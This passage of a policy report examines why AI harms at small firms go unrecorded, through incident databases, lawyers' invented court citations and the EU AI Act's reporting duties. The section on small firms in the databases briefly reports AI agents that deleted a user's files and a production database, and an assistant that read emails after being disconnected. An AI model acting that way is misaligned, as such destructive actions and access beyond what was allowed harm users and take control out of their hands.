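Companies that had supplied the AI system involved had already mentioned that type of risk in their filings in 58% of cases. The share was 38% for companies that had both supplied and used the system, and 24% for those that had only used it. This result is the most relevant to small firms, because they nearly always use AI systems without supplying them. It seems plausible that firms pay less attention to the risks of AI they bought than of AI they built, and that a firm that has never thought about a risk is slower to recognise it as the cause of a harm.

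That goes well beyond what Allmendinger and colleagues measured, which is whether a company warned investors about a general type of risk. A company can warn about biased algorithms every year without disclosing any particular biased decision. The gap may also have more to do with particular companies than with their roles. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents. Tesla had disclosed the type of risk before 93% of its incidents, while Amazon's filings mentioned it for only 8 of its 150. Allmendinger and colleagues also suggest that firms that only use AI may cover its risks with general warnings about defective products.

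Another of their comparisons isn't direct evidence on company size. Eight companies had disclosed the type of risk before 54% of their incidents, compared with 17% for the other 137 companies. But the eight were those with the most disclosed incidents, so they would tend to have a high rate whatever their size. All 137 are also registered with the regulator, and few can be nearly as small as a clinic.

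The remaining 6,771 incidents involve no registered company, but they can't all be attributed to small firms. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, and TikTok, Anthropic and X come next among the unregistered companies. A quarter of the 6,771 are cases of deliberate misuse, such as scams, in which no responsible organisation is named. Others involve public bodies. The rest would include small firms, but also other large private companies and foreign companies that don't file in the United States.

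### Smaller companies on the London market

British annual reports allow a comparison between larger and smaller companies. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to search 9,821 reports from 1,362 London-listed companies for passages about AI. The larger companies are mostly on the London Stock Exchange's Main Market, and many smaller ones are on a market called AIM. The figures below are for reports published in 2025.

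| | Main Market | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Reports studied | 703 | 171 |
| Mention AI at all | 77.5% | 36.8% |
| Say the company uses AI | 55.6% | 30.4% |
| Mention a risk from AI | 57.8% | 6.4% |

Main Market companies were almost twice as likely as AIM companies to say they used AI, but nine times as likely to mention a risk from it. AIM companies' lower use of AI therefore can't explain most of the gap in reported risks. Jaworski and Sutton think the likely reasons are AIM's lighter governance rules and the companies' smaller size and resources. AIM companies must still describe their main risks, but they don't have to follow the corporate governance code that applies to larger companies.

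The firm that supplied most of the reports covered about 95% of the 350 largest companies but only about 28% of those on AIM, so Jaworski and Sutton had to scan some of the missing reports themselves. If the smallest and least organised companies are still missing, the true gap may be wider. Jaworski and Sutton also left out 676 reports that had no market label. When they assigned most of these to the Main Market, the share mentioning a risk there fell to 46.9%, still seven times the AIM figure. A person checked the model's work only on reports from large companies.

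The bigger problem is that mentioning a risk is different from reporting a harm. The model flagged past harm in seven of the 9,821 reports, and after reading the passages, Jaworski and Sutton concluded that only four of the reports described real incidents caused by AI. That is too few to compare by company size. The study does suggest that smaller companies write less about what could go wrong with their AI, even when they have shareholders and auditors. A four-person clinic has neither, and doesn't publish an annual report of this kind.

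### Small firms in the database

None of these sources gives a count of incidents involving small deployers, because the databases don't appear to record firm size. Agarwal and Nene compared the data fields of the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and found that both had fields for the developer and the deployer. The AIAAIC repository also had fields for country, sector, technology, purpose and more, but neither database had one for the number of staff or the turnover of the firm involved. MIT adds severity scores for ten kinds of harm, but lists nothing about firm size. Mengesha and colleagues could filter the OECD monitor by country, type of AI task and type of harm, and they mention no filter for firm size.

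Anyone looking for small firms therefore has to read the entries. The AI Incident Database has a page for each person, company or group in an entry. Its page *small businesses* lists two incidents, both with small businesses as the victims and each based on a single report. In early 2024, Meta's automated advertising system reportedly spent more of the businesses' money than they had authorised. That April, scammers were reported to be using AI to copy small firms' videos and logos and sell cheap imitations of their products.

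The database may still include small deployers. Editors seem to use "small businesses" for a group of firms, and a clinic named in an article would probably get a page under its own name. But a researcher would already have to know about the clinic to find that page.

The closest cases among recent entries involve people who run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The AI Incident Database's *ai agent system deployers* page links to several. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly deleted most of the files in the home folder of a start-up founder's Mac. It also reportedly deleted a software engineer's live production database during a test. An assistant from the company Instinct reportedly summarised a product founder's old emails after the founder disconnected it from Google.

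In these three cases, the AI harmed the person who used it, which makes them much easier to report than the heart attack at the clinic. A founder who has lost a folder of files can complain about OpenAI in public without admitting fault towards a customer, and may get some sympathy. A doctor who complained about the booking assistant would have to explain why the clinic had let it answer a patient with chest pain.

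An older entry does involve a third party that used a large company's technology to serve the public. *Nothing, Forever* was a sitcom that AI wrote and broadcast non-stop on the live-streaming site Twitch. Twitch temporarily banned the show after one segment contained transphobic and homophobic lines meant as comedy. Richards and colleagues use it as an example of a business or individual deploying a large technology company's language model, though they don't say how big the show's producer was. The incident came to light because the harmful output was broadcast live and a large platform acted on it, whereas only the patient sees a chat with a clinic.

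In other cases, the deployer's size is unknown. The AI Incident Database has a page for *Unknown* developers and deployers, where one entry describes an employee whom a computer program allegedly dismissed and then locked out of the building. The entry doesn't name the employer, even though it has 20 reports attached.

None of these entries depended on a small firm admitting that its AI had harmed a customer. They are only a few examples, but they fit the idea that harm involving a small firm gets into a database when somebody outside the firm can see it or when the firm is the victim. Small deployers are generally scarce in the databases, though lawyers who file invented citations are an important exception.

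### How to sort the incidents by firm size

Large companies' names dominate the AI Incident Database. Each part of the formula for incidents on record could explain this. Exposure is enormous, since Google and Facebook run services that billions of people use. Harm per use may differ too, because a fault in a Tesla at motorway speed is more dangerous than a fault in a shop's chatbot. Reporters also have more reason to write about Tesla than about the shop.

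Much of the record also involves services that no small firm runs, such as social networks and worldwide search engines. The useful comparison is between a large and a small firm that use similar AI for similar work, such as the chain and the clinic, but the published totals count those cases together with car crashes and deepfakes.

Researchers could get closer to an answer with existing data. Allmendinger and colleagues have released their labels for all 9,001 incidents, which include who is responsible: a registered company, a private AI company, another company, a public body, a person or nobody named. Researchers could take the incidents in which a business used AI in its own work, look up how many people the business employed at the time, and sort the incidents into the size classes used in official surveys. They should also note whether each case came to light through a victim, a worker,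 a court, a journalist or the firm itself.

A person should check the labels for deployers, which are among the least reliable, since the two language models agreed on them less consistently than on providers. The researchers should also keep deployers that an article describes but doesn't name, such as "a US regional bank". Dropping them could remove small firms in particular, because journalists may not bother to name a firm that readers don't know.

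The next step is to compare this result with how much small firms use AI. If firms with fewer than 250 staff accounted for a third of business use of AI, as the American job figures roughly suggest, but had only 5% of the recorded incidents, they would have about a tenth as many recorded incidents per unit of use as larger firms. Even a gap that large could mean that small firms use AI more safely.

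Comparing deaths with lesser harms could help show whether small firms under-report harms or use AI more safely. Deaths are hard to hide, so their reporting rate probably differs less between large and small firms than the rate for lesser harms. Suppose the databases contained 10 deaths and 200 lesser harms at large firms, but 2 deaths and 4 lesser harms at small ones. If both used AI for similar tasks, the 2 deaths should have come with about 40 lesser harms, and the missing 36 would point to under-reporting. If small firms used AI more safely, deaths and lesser harms should both be rarer, in about the same proportion. MIT's severity scores would make this comparison fairly easy to try, although there may be too few deaths at small firms to give a clear answer.

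A more direct test would start with a list of harms from outside the databases, compiled without regard to publicity, such as insurance claims or court decisions. Researchers could then calculate what share of those harms each database contains, separately for large and small firms. That share is the database's reporting rate for harms of that kind. The list must not over-represent large firms, which rules out most sources. Court decisions about lawyers' use of AI are among the more promising sources, because a judge has to read what a lawyer files whether the lawyer works alone or at a large firm.

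## Invented citations in lawyers' court filings

Lawyers normally have to cite earlier decisions that support what they are asking a court to do. Many now ask a chatbot to find those decisions, and chatbots sometimes invent them. An invented case, often called a hallucination, can look genuine, with the names of two parties, a court, a year, and a volume and page number. If the lawyer pastes it into a brief (a written argument to the court) without looking it up, it becomes part of the court's file.

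Once a lawyer files a brief that cites an invented case, at least two outsiders have a reason to look the case up. The opposing lawyer has to answer the brief and gains from discrediting it. The judge, or the judge's clerk, should read a decision before relying on it. When lawyers don't check their own citations, these people have to do it (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, *Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026). If the judge then writes about the invented case in a ruling, anyone can read the ruling, and it often names the lawyer. The error can therefore become public without the firm admitting it or a journalist reporting it.

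### A small firm against an airline

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, a small New York firm, represented a passenger suing an airline for personal injury. According to Charlotin's entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database, the firm's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their limited subscription to a legal database made federal decisions hard to find. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged these citations, the firm's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name was on a fake opinion.

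The doctor in the four-person clinic could keep the heart attack quiet by doing nothing. These lawyers did much more to defend their mistake and still failed, because the other side had a reason to check the citations and was able to.

### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds cases through tips and targeted searches, and uses software to extract and tag the details. A case normally qualifies only if a court found or implied that somebody relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions for decisions that discuss unconfirmed AI use.

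Vaquill AI, a legal data company, analysed the 10 October version of the record, in which 1,492 of the 2,184 cases were American. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Most of the American cases therefore came from individuals, who are even smaller users of AI than small firms.

It is fairly easy to tell when AI caused an error in a court filing, though this is hard for a clinic. Before chatbots, lawyers misread and misquoted cases but rarely cited ones that didn't exist, so an invented case suggests AI. The database lists the AI tool only as "Implied" in 321 of the 587 entries for American lawyers, which suggests that many courts inferred the use of AI themselves.

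Charlotin's database is still incomplete. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared it in June with the warnings that Westlaw, a commercial legal database, attaches to decisions that discuss invented citations. Charlotin had about 720 federal cases to Westlaw's 645, but about 340 state cases to Westlaw's 152. State courts hear most American lawsuits, including the divorces, evictions and disputed wills that make up much of the work of many small practices. If rulings from these courts are the hardest to find, the cases missing from both sources may come disproportionately from small practices.

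Recorded cases have fallen this year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin told Robert that this is largely because AI tools have improved. That is plausible, but judges may also have grown tired of writing about a familiar problem, in which case fewer invented citations would be reported even if just as many were filed. Better tools may also replace invented cases with errors that are harder to spot, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's point.

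### Who files them

The database doesn't record firm size. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (October 2025), Pfefferkorn looked it up for 114 American cases that involved lawyers or paralegals, with court orders dated from June 2023 to early October 2025. Pfefferkorn identified the responsible lawyer from each order, or from the court's docket if the order didn't say, and got the number of lawyers at each firm from its website or a directory. Sometimes Pfefferkorn had to guess that a lawyer worked alone, for example from a firm name like "Law Office of Jane Smith".

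Some cases involved more than one firm, so the total came to 129 firms, including two government offices. Of these, 90% were small: 65 were solo practices and 51 had between 2 and 25 lawyers. Eleven private firms were larger, and two of those, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, had more than 1,000 lawyers.

This is almost the reverse of the AI Incident Database, where large technology companies appear most often. But most American law firms are small, so small practices would dominate any fair list of lawyers' mistakes. The 90% means little unless we know how many lawyers work in them.

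The State Bar of California's *Bar Brief 3* reports that 21% of the state's active lawyers work alone and 37% work in law firms, and it divides those in firms by firm size. The table below leaves out government lawyers, company lawyers and others outside private practice.

| Size of practice | Share of private firms in Pfefferkorn's cases | Share of California lawyers in private practice |
|---|---|---|
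| One lawyer | 51% | 36% |
| 2 to 200 lawyers | 44% | 47% |
| More than 200 lawyers | 5% | 17% |

Relative to their numbers, solo lawyers appeared in these cases about five times as often as lawyers in firms of more than 200. The comparison is rough because it uses national cases but only one state's lawyers, and only six firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were that large. The result also depends on which figures are used for the lawyer population. In 1995, about 47% of American lawyers in private practice worked alone, according to American Bar Foundation figures in *Percentage of Solo Lawyers in Private Practice*. If that were still true, solo practices' 51% share would be close to what chance would produce, though large firms might still be underrepresented.

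Pfefferkorn's sample is also getting old. The database now has about five times as many American entries involving lawyers, and updating the shares would mean looking up hundreds more firms.

### Why small practices turn up so often

Part of the explanation may be that small practices do more of the work in which this mistake can happen. Many lawyers at large firms negotiate mergers or draft loan agreements and seldom file anything in court, while a solo lawyer may file several briefs a week. The right comparison is therefore with small practices' share of court filings, for which there seems to be no national figure. There is a hint in Pfefferkorn's sample, where the lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%. People who sue an employer or an insurer often hire a small practice, while the company they sue can afford a large one.

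Small practices may also make more mistakes per filing. A solo lawyer has no junior colleague to check the citations. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that proper checking can also cost money, because many opinions are available only on paid services such as Westlaw and Lexis. The lawyers in *Mata* ran into this problem. Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case, and all five worked alone or in small firms. One of them appeared in four cases within 30 days. A large firm would probably have assigned someone to check that lawyer's work after the first case.

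The remaining possibility is that large firms make the same mistakes but keep them out of the public record. This could happen because their staff catch invented cases before filing, which spares the court and the client any harm. Large firms would then do less harm per use. But if a large firm files an invented case, hears about it from the other side and quietly files a corrected brief, the harm has happened and the public may never learn of it. Large firms would then have a lower reporting rate than small ones.

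### How a large firm almost corrected its way out

*Lacey v. State Farm*, a dispute over an insurance claim, shows how a quiet correction might work. K&L Gates and the much smaller Ellis George represented the plaintiff. Michael Wilner, a retired judge, described the events in a sanctions order filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025). The court had appointed him as special master to settle arguments over which documents the insurer had to hand over.

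A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to write an outline for a brief and sent it to K&L Gates without mentioning the AI. Lawyers there used the outline in the brief and didn't ask where the research came from. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

Wilner found the argument persuasive enough to look up the cases, but he could not find two of them, so he emailed the lawyers. Later that day K&L Gates sent a new version without those two, along with a note thanking him for catching errors that had been "inadvertently included". The firm didn't mention AI in the note, and about half a dozen AI errors were still in the text. The lawyers admitted under oath what had happened only after Wilner formally demanded an explanation. He threw out the briefs and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100.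 The plaintiff didn't have to pay any of that, but he refused her request for documents because of her lawyers' mistake.

If Wilner had accepted the second version, there would have been no ruling and so no entry in Charlotin's database. Having more lawyers didn't help much, since those at K&L Gates trusted work that nobody had checked. Someone outside the large firm found its mistake by looking up the cases, much as happened with the small firm in *Mata*.

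The same thing happened to Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known firms, in April 2026. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner told it about errors in an emergency motion. The firm then wrote to the judge and rechecked its other filings in the matter, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. The motion contained about 42 inaccuracies. The firm's lawyers had not followed its AI policy, and its own review had missed the false citations, The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports.

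These two cases show that large firms' internal checks can fail, but not how often large firms correct errors without telling a judge. Any firm can try to do that, but a large firm may be better at it because it can quickly assign several people to the problem. But its opponent is often another large firm, which can afford to check every citation and has a strong incentive to tell the judge about errors.

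Errors by small practices may be less likely to be caught, because their opponents are more often solo lawyers or people without a lawyer, who may not have a Westlaw subscription. Even well-staffed opponents miss errors. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, about half of the cases in one side's brief did not exist or came from a different court than the brief claimed. The appeals judges discovered this themselves and asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. If opponents overlook more errors by small practices than by large firms, the true share from small practices is higher than 90%.

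The existing record doesn't show which of these explanations matters most, because it contains only the errors that somebody caught and a court then wrote about. Researchers could check every citation in a random sample of filings to learn how often firms of each size make mistakes, and what share of those mistakes reached a ruling. Software could do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues tested a checker built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, on excerpts from briefs in which they had planted errors. It found 84% of the false citations but, judging by its scores, more than half of its warnings were false alarms, so a person would still have to review them.

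### When outsiders do the checking

Whatever explains the 90%, small practices' errors clearly do get reported here. In court, an opponent or a judge can notice the error, suspect AI and put both on the public record without the firm's help. A single invented case is enough to reveal the problem, even though a solo lawyer files too few briefs to see a pattern. Outside checking can therefore replace self-reporting if the checker can recognise the error and the result becomes public.

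It also changes a lawyer's incentive to admit an invented citation. The clinic stayed silent because it had only a 2% chance of being found out. A lawyer whose opponent is about to look up every citation faces a much higher chance, and courts have penalized concealment more heavily. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 penalty and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming, according to Vaquill AI. A reduction in penalty too small to persuade the clinic to come forward could well persuade a lawyer whose citations are about to be checked.

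But most of what lawyers write never goes to a court. Hicks (2026) observes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that AI's legal mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. Even in a filing, an opponent who points out an invented case has no reason to mention a good argument that the chatbot left out.

An advice letter may get no outside check. Suppose a solo lawyer uses a chatbot to draft a letter telling a tenant that she has 30 days to contest an eviction, when she has only ten. She misses the deadline and loses her home. No judge reads the letter, and she may never learn that the advice was wrong or that AI wrote it. If the other side of a contract has a lawyer, that lawyer will also read it, but on behalf of their own client. If a chatbot's mistake leaves a shop owner paying for repairs that the landlord should cover, the landlord's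 lawyer may notice it and say nothing.

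## The EU AI Act's reporting duties and the small firm

Opposing lawyers in court look for errors because finding one helps their client. Where nobody outside a firm has a reason to look, lawmakers can require the firm to report harm. The European Union did so in its AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems sold or used in its member states. The reporting duties apply to companies of every size but cover only some uses of AI. They also depend on rules that EU lawmakers postponed this summer until at least December 2027.

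### What counts as a serious incident

The Act requires reports only of a "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the power supply
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
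- serious harm to property or the environment

Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that this year's amendments did not change the definition.

The word "indirectly" matters because a person often acts between the AI's output and the harm. The clinic's booking assistant did not cause the heart attack, but it may have delayed treatment. When a recruiter rejects an applicant because software ranked her last, the recruiter has made the decision, but the ranking led to it.

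Draft guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive, counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible incidents or malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. But the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised this. A shop owner who can't pay for a legal opinion, as a bank can, would have to guess whether a €20,000 loss is "serious harm to property", and would probably decide that it isn't.

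### Who has to tell whom

The main duty falls on the provider. Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes AI in certain regulated products and in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The provider of such a system must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products, in the country where it happened. The provider must do this as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The European Commission's *Article 73* page also gives the latest dates:

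| Type of incident | Latest report after becoming aware of it |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A provider short of time may send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must also investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It may not alter the system in ways that could obscure the cause until it has told the authority. The authority must then notify the Commission immediately and take appropriate measures within seven days.

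Article 26(5) separately requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system in line with the provider's instructions. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

A deployer has to report under Article 73 only if it can't reach the provider, a condition that some summaries of the Act leave out. Otherwise the deployer must notify the authority, and the provider must investigate and file the full report. Article 26 sets neither a form nor a deadline in days for the deployer's notice. A small firm therefore can't leave everything to its supplier, but it doesn't normally have to work out what went wrong inside the software.

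The deadlines are ambiguous in a way that could matter to small firms' suppliers. The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The mention of the deployer may cover only cases where the deployer must report the incident itself, but it could also mean that the provider's 15 days start when the deployer finds out. An agency that waited three weeks before emailing its supplier would then have made the supplier late. On either reading, no deadline starts if nobody recognises the harm.

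Under Article 72, providers must also collect and review information about how their systems perform after they sell them. This may be the most useful duty where many small firms use AI, because in the earlier example of 4,000 small firms sharing one AI assistant, only the supplier could see the pattern. But a supplier can review only what its customers pass on and what it can find in its own logs.

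### How a recruitment agency's report can fail

Suppose a recruitment agency in Lisbon with 12 staff buys a tool that ranks CVs. The tool marks applicants down for long gaps between jobs. Disabled applicants have more of these gaps because of illness, so the tool rejects many who could do the work. EU law bans discrimination against disabled people in hiring, so this could well be a serious incident. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and once the postponed rules apply, both the agency and its supplier should have duties to report.

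The agency first has to notice. Suppose 100 people apply for each job, six of them disabled, and the tool picks about ten for the shortlist. A fair tool would give each applicant a 10% chance, while this one gives disabled applicants only 5%. If the applicants' chances are independent, the probability that no disabled person reaches the shortlist is:

fair tool: 0.9^6 = 53%

biased tool: 0.95^6 = 74%

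A shortlist without a disabled applicant is therefore normal even when the tool is fair, and the result of one vacancy is almost no evidence of whether it is biased. Over 30 vacancies, a fair tool should shortlist about 18 disabled applicants and the biased one about nine. The fair tool's total would normally vary by about four through chance, so nine would look suspicious. An agency that filled 30 jobs a year could spot a bias this large within a year, provided it knew which applicants were disabled.

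A recruitment agency usually doesn't know which applicants are disabled, because few people mention a disability on a CV and EU privacy law restricts the use of health data. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, loosens this restriction somewhat. Under the Act's new Article 4a, deployers of high-risk systems may use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. But they don't have to look for bias, and if they use the data, they must control access to it, document its use and delete it afterwards. A national agency with a data protection officer is more likely to try this than an agency with 12 staff.

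An applicant could report the harm instead. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, helps make decisions about them. That should help her attribute the harm to the software, since she at least knows it was involved. She can also complain directly to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. But she sees only her own rejection, and she may reasonably assume that someone else was better qualified.

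Suppose she complains to the agency, and its owner finds that the tool penalised her for an 18-month gap. The agency must inform the provider and the authority only once it has "identified" a serious incident. The owner therefore has to recognise that the low ranking may breach EU law, a question that might take a court months to decide.

The owner also has a reason not to look too closely. A deployer must stop using a system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions. The agency receives 3,000 CVs a year, and without the system, reading them all at five minutes each would take 250 hours. A large agency would have more CVs to read, but it might already have a second tool or staff it could move to the job.

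If the owner does email the provider, the provider has to judge whether its tool was the likely cause. It might blame the agency's settings, or the recruiter who made the final choice. The Lisbon agency is one customer among thousands, so it has less leverage than a national agency that could threaten to cancel a large contract. Its email could still matter more than the owner expects. If 2,000 agencies use the tool and 5% of them each pass on one complaint about the same fault in a year, the provider receives 100 complaints. If the complaints come from several countries, the provider may have only two days to report.

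Deployers must keep the logs of a high-risk system that are under their control for at least six months, which may not be long enough for people who complain late. A disabled applicant who learns a year later that other disabled people had the same experience may find that the logs from her own application have been deleted.

The authority may not be ready either. In June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities meant to oversee the Act, according to the trade publication Forkast.

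The report may also go to another country. If the same company made both the CV tool and the general-purpose AI model behind it, that company must report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The AI Office must then inform the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which for a provider based in Dublin would be Ireland. Article 73's usual rule, that the report goes to the country where the harm happened, does not apply. The small agency's notice may then be the only one the Act requires anyone to send to the Portuguese authority.

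### What the Act leaves out

Even a complete report may never become public. Under Article 73, reports go to authorities and the Commission, and no one is required to publish them. The AI Office has to publish its decisions on breaches of the Act, with the names of the parties, but a report that leads to no such decision can remain unpublished. Volunteers at the AI Incident Database would then still have to wait for a journalist or a victim to make the incident public.

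Most of the harms described so far from small firms' use of AI would not need to be reported, because the Act requires a report only when the system is high-risk and the result meets the definition of a serious incident.

| Small firm and harm | High-risk system? | Serious incident? | Must the provider report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter's CV tool rejects disabled applicants | Yes | Probably, if this breaks EU discrimination law | Probably |
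| A clinic's booking assistant delays treatment of a heart attack | Probably not, if sold only for booking | Yes, if it led to serious harm to health | Probably not |
| A lawyer's chatbot gets an eviction deadline wrong | No | Unclear | No |
| A shop's chatbot promises a refund the shop won't give | No | No | No |

The clinic is the most troubling case. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act takes from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. If the supplier sold the assistant for deciding how urgently patients need emergency care, it would probably be high-risk, because the Act lists that use. If the supplier sold it for making appointments, it probably isn't, even though patients will describe their symptoms to it. If the same reply harmed the same patient, whether the harm had to be reported could therefore depend on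 how the supplier had described the assistant.

The law practice falls outside Article 73 because the Act's list covers AI that helps judges interpret and apply the law, but not AI that lawyers use for their own research and drafting. Medical devices that use AI are largely outside Article 73 because device law has its own reporting rules. Article 73 requires their providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

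Under Article 25, a firm that changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the role of provider. The original company is then no longer the provider of that specific system, and if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses in advance, it doesn't have to hand over its documentation. Suppose a one-person recruiting firm pastes a few CVs into a free general-purpose chatbot and asks it to rank them. It is debatable whether this changes the chatbot's intended purpose, but if it does, the recruiter could owe the full Article 73 report and investigation without knowing that the Act applies.

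### When the duties start

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set most of the duties for providers and deployers. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to the European Parliament and Council, technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs unjustifiably.

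Article 26, which contains the deployer's duty to inform, is in Section 3 and was postponed with the rest of that section. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which lawmakers did not postpone. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions they did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026, and *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a widely used copy of the Act, gives the same date. On paper, then, providers have had to report serious incidents since August, more than a year before deployers have to tell providers about them.

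Sources disagree about what this means in practice. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, a page that tracks the legislation, treats Articles 72 and 73 as already binding on providers of AI in certain regulated products. This reading is defensible because the original Act delayed all the duties for such products until August 2027, while the new wording delays only Chapter III and so seems to bring the reporting duty forward by a year.

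A presentation from the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate EU laws, reaches a different conclusion. Article 6, which determines which AI systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so no system counts as high-risk until that article applies. Duties for high-risk systems elsewhere in the Act may formally apply before then, but they have no practical effect because no one is yet subject to them.

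The Council's reading is more convincing because Article 73 covers only providers of high-risk systems. The presentation dates from the 2025 negotiations, but the final law postponed the same sections. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that "applicable" in EU law normally means that a regulator can enforce the rule. Article 73 seems to be an exception until at least December 2027, so a shortage of reports this year would not be evidence that AI is safe or that firms are hiding anything.

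Some systems may stay outside the rules even after that date. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's high-risk duties generally don't apply to systems already on the market when Chapter III takes effect, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sold one copy of a CV tool in 2026 can still sell the same tool in 2029, and neither the supplier nor the agencies that buy it would have to report a serious incident under the Act. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, but no such deadline applies to systems for private firms.

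How many harms this exempts depends on how often suppliers redesign their products. Online software changes often, and a supplier that replaces the model behind its CV tool may well have changed the design significantly. But the exemption gives suppliers a reason to describe changes as minor. A small agency can hardly check whether that description is accurate, and may not know whether its tool is covered.

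Firms also seem to have no final guidance on how to report. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to its *AI Act* (2025) page. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. The delay matters less while the duty is not in effect, but a large company can prepare from a draft more easily than a small one, which may never hear of it.

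### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates of the Act's costs date from 2021, when the Commission proposed the law. The Commission expected compliance to cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, or roughly 4% of its value. Verifying that the system met the rules would cost its provider another €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission expected firms that only use such a system to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

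The estimated cost is much higher for the quality management system that providers need, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their AI. A study for the Commission led by Andrea Renda, of the think tank CEPS, estimated that setting one up from nothing would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,000 a year.

Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used such figures to argue that a small business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system and lose 40% of its profit. Renda and two colleagues replied that this applied the costs of a firm with no quality system too widely. The duty to have a quality system falls on providers, so a recruitment agency that only uses a CV tool wouldn't pay for one directly. Its supplier might pass on some of the cost, but could spread it over thousands of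 customers.

The agency's own costs are closer to the Commission's figure for oversight. Suppose these are €6,000 a year whatever the size of the firm.

| | Lisbon agency | National agency |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 12 | 1,200 |
| CVs a year | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| Cost per member of staff | €500 | €5 |
| Cost per CV | €2.00 | €0.02 |

If both agencies pay a flat €6,000, the small one pays 100 times as much per CV as the national one. But supervising more CVs takes more work. If each CV added ten cents to the €6,000, the small agency would pay €2.10 per CV, still more than 17 times the national agency's €0.12.

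These estimates mostly cover building, documenting and supervising AI, and include little about the cost of reporting a harm. For small firms, much of the work of reporting would come before any harm occurs, because somebody has to learn the rules. If this took one day, the 4,000 small firms that share an AI assistant would together spend 4,000 days on it, while one large deployer with the same total use would spend one. Most of the small firms would have no harm to report that year, so an owner who skipped the task would save a day and usually face no consequences.

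### Relief for smaller firms

The Act has always made some allowances for SMEs. This year's amendments added more and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), extended several to "small mid-caps", firms that exceed the SME limits but have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or assets of up to €129 million.

| Relief | Who benefits | Effect on incident reporting |
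|---|---|---|
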